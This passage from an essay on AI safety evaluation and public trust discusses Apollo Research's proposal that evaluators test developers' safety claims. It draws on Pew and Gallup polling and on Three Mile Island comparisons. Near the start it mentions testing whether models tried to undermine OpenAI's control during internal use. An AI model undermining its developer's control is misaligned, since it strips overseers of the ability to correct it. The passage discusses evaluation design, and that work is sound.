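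Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo is testing four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. This approach is closer to a design basis than to a risk calculation, because the claims state what the company must show. It shares the weakness of a design basis, since a model could do harm in a way that none of the four claims covers.

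### Whom the public trusts

Polls from 2025 suggest that Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025, 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. When Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries that spring, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States.

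These questions are about the government in general because there is no AI regulator to name. That makes them hard to compare with the Pennsylvania polls of 1980 and 1981, in which people had a regulator to judge separately from the utility, and rated the NRC far higher.

People distinguish between kinds of evaluators. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 72 percent thought independent experts should test AI for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. People near Three Mile Island also gave university and independent scientists some of their highest reliability ratings. AI companies may therefore gain credibility by bringing in outside evaluators.

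The Gallup question left out who would choose the experts and what they could publish, and people might answer differently if they knew the terms at OpenAI. The Gallup survey and both Pew surveys also came before the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones wrote in November 2026 of "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology, but approval of a product doesn't measure trust in the people who check it. Pollsters could learn more by repeating the 2025 questions and adding two new ones, one about an evaluator chosen by the company and one about an evaluator chosen by someone else.
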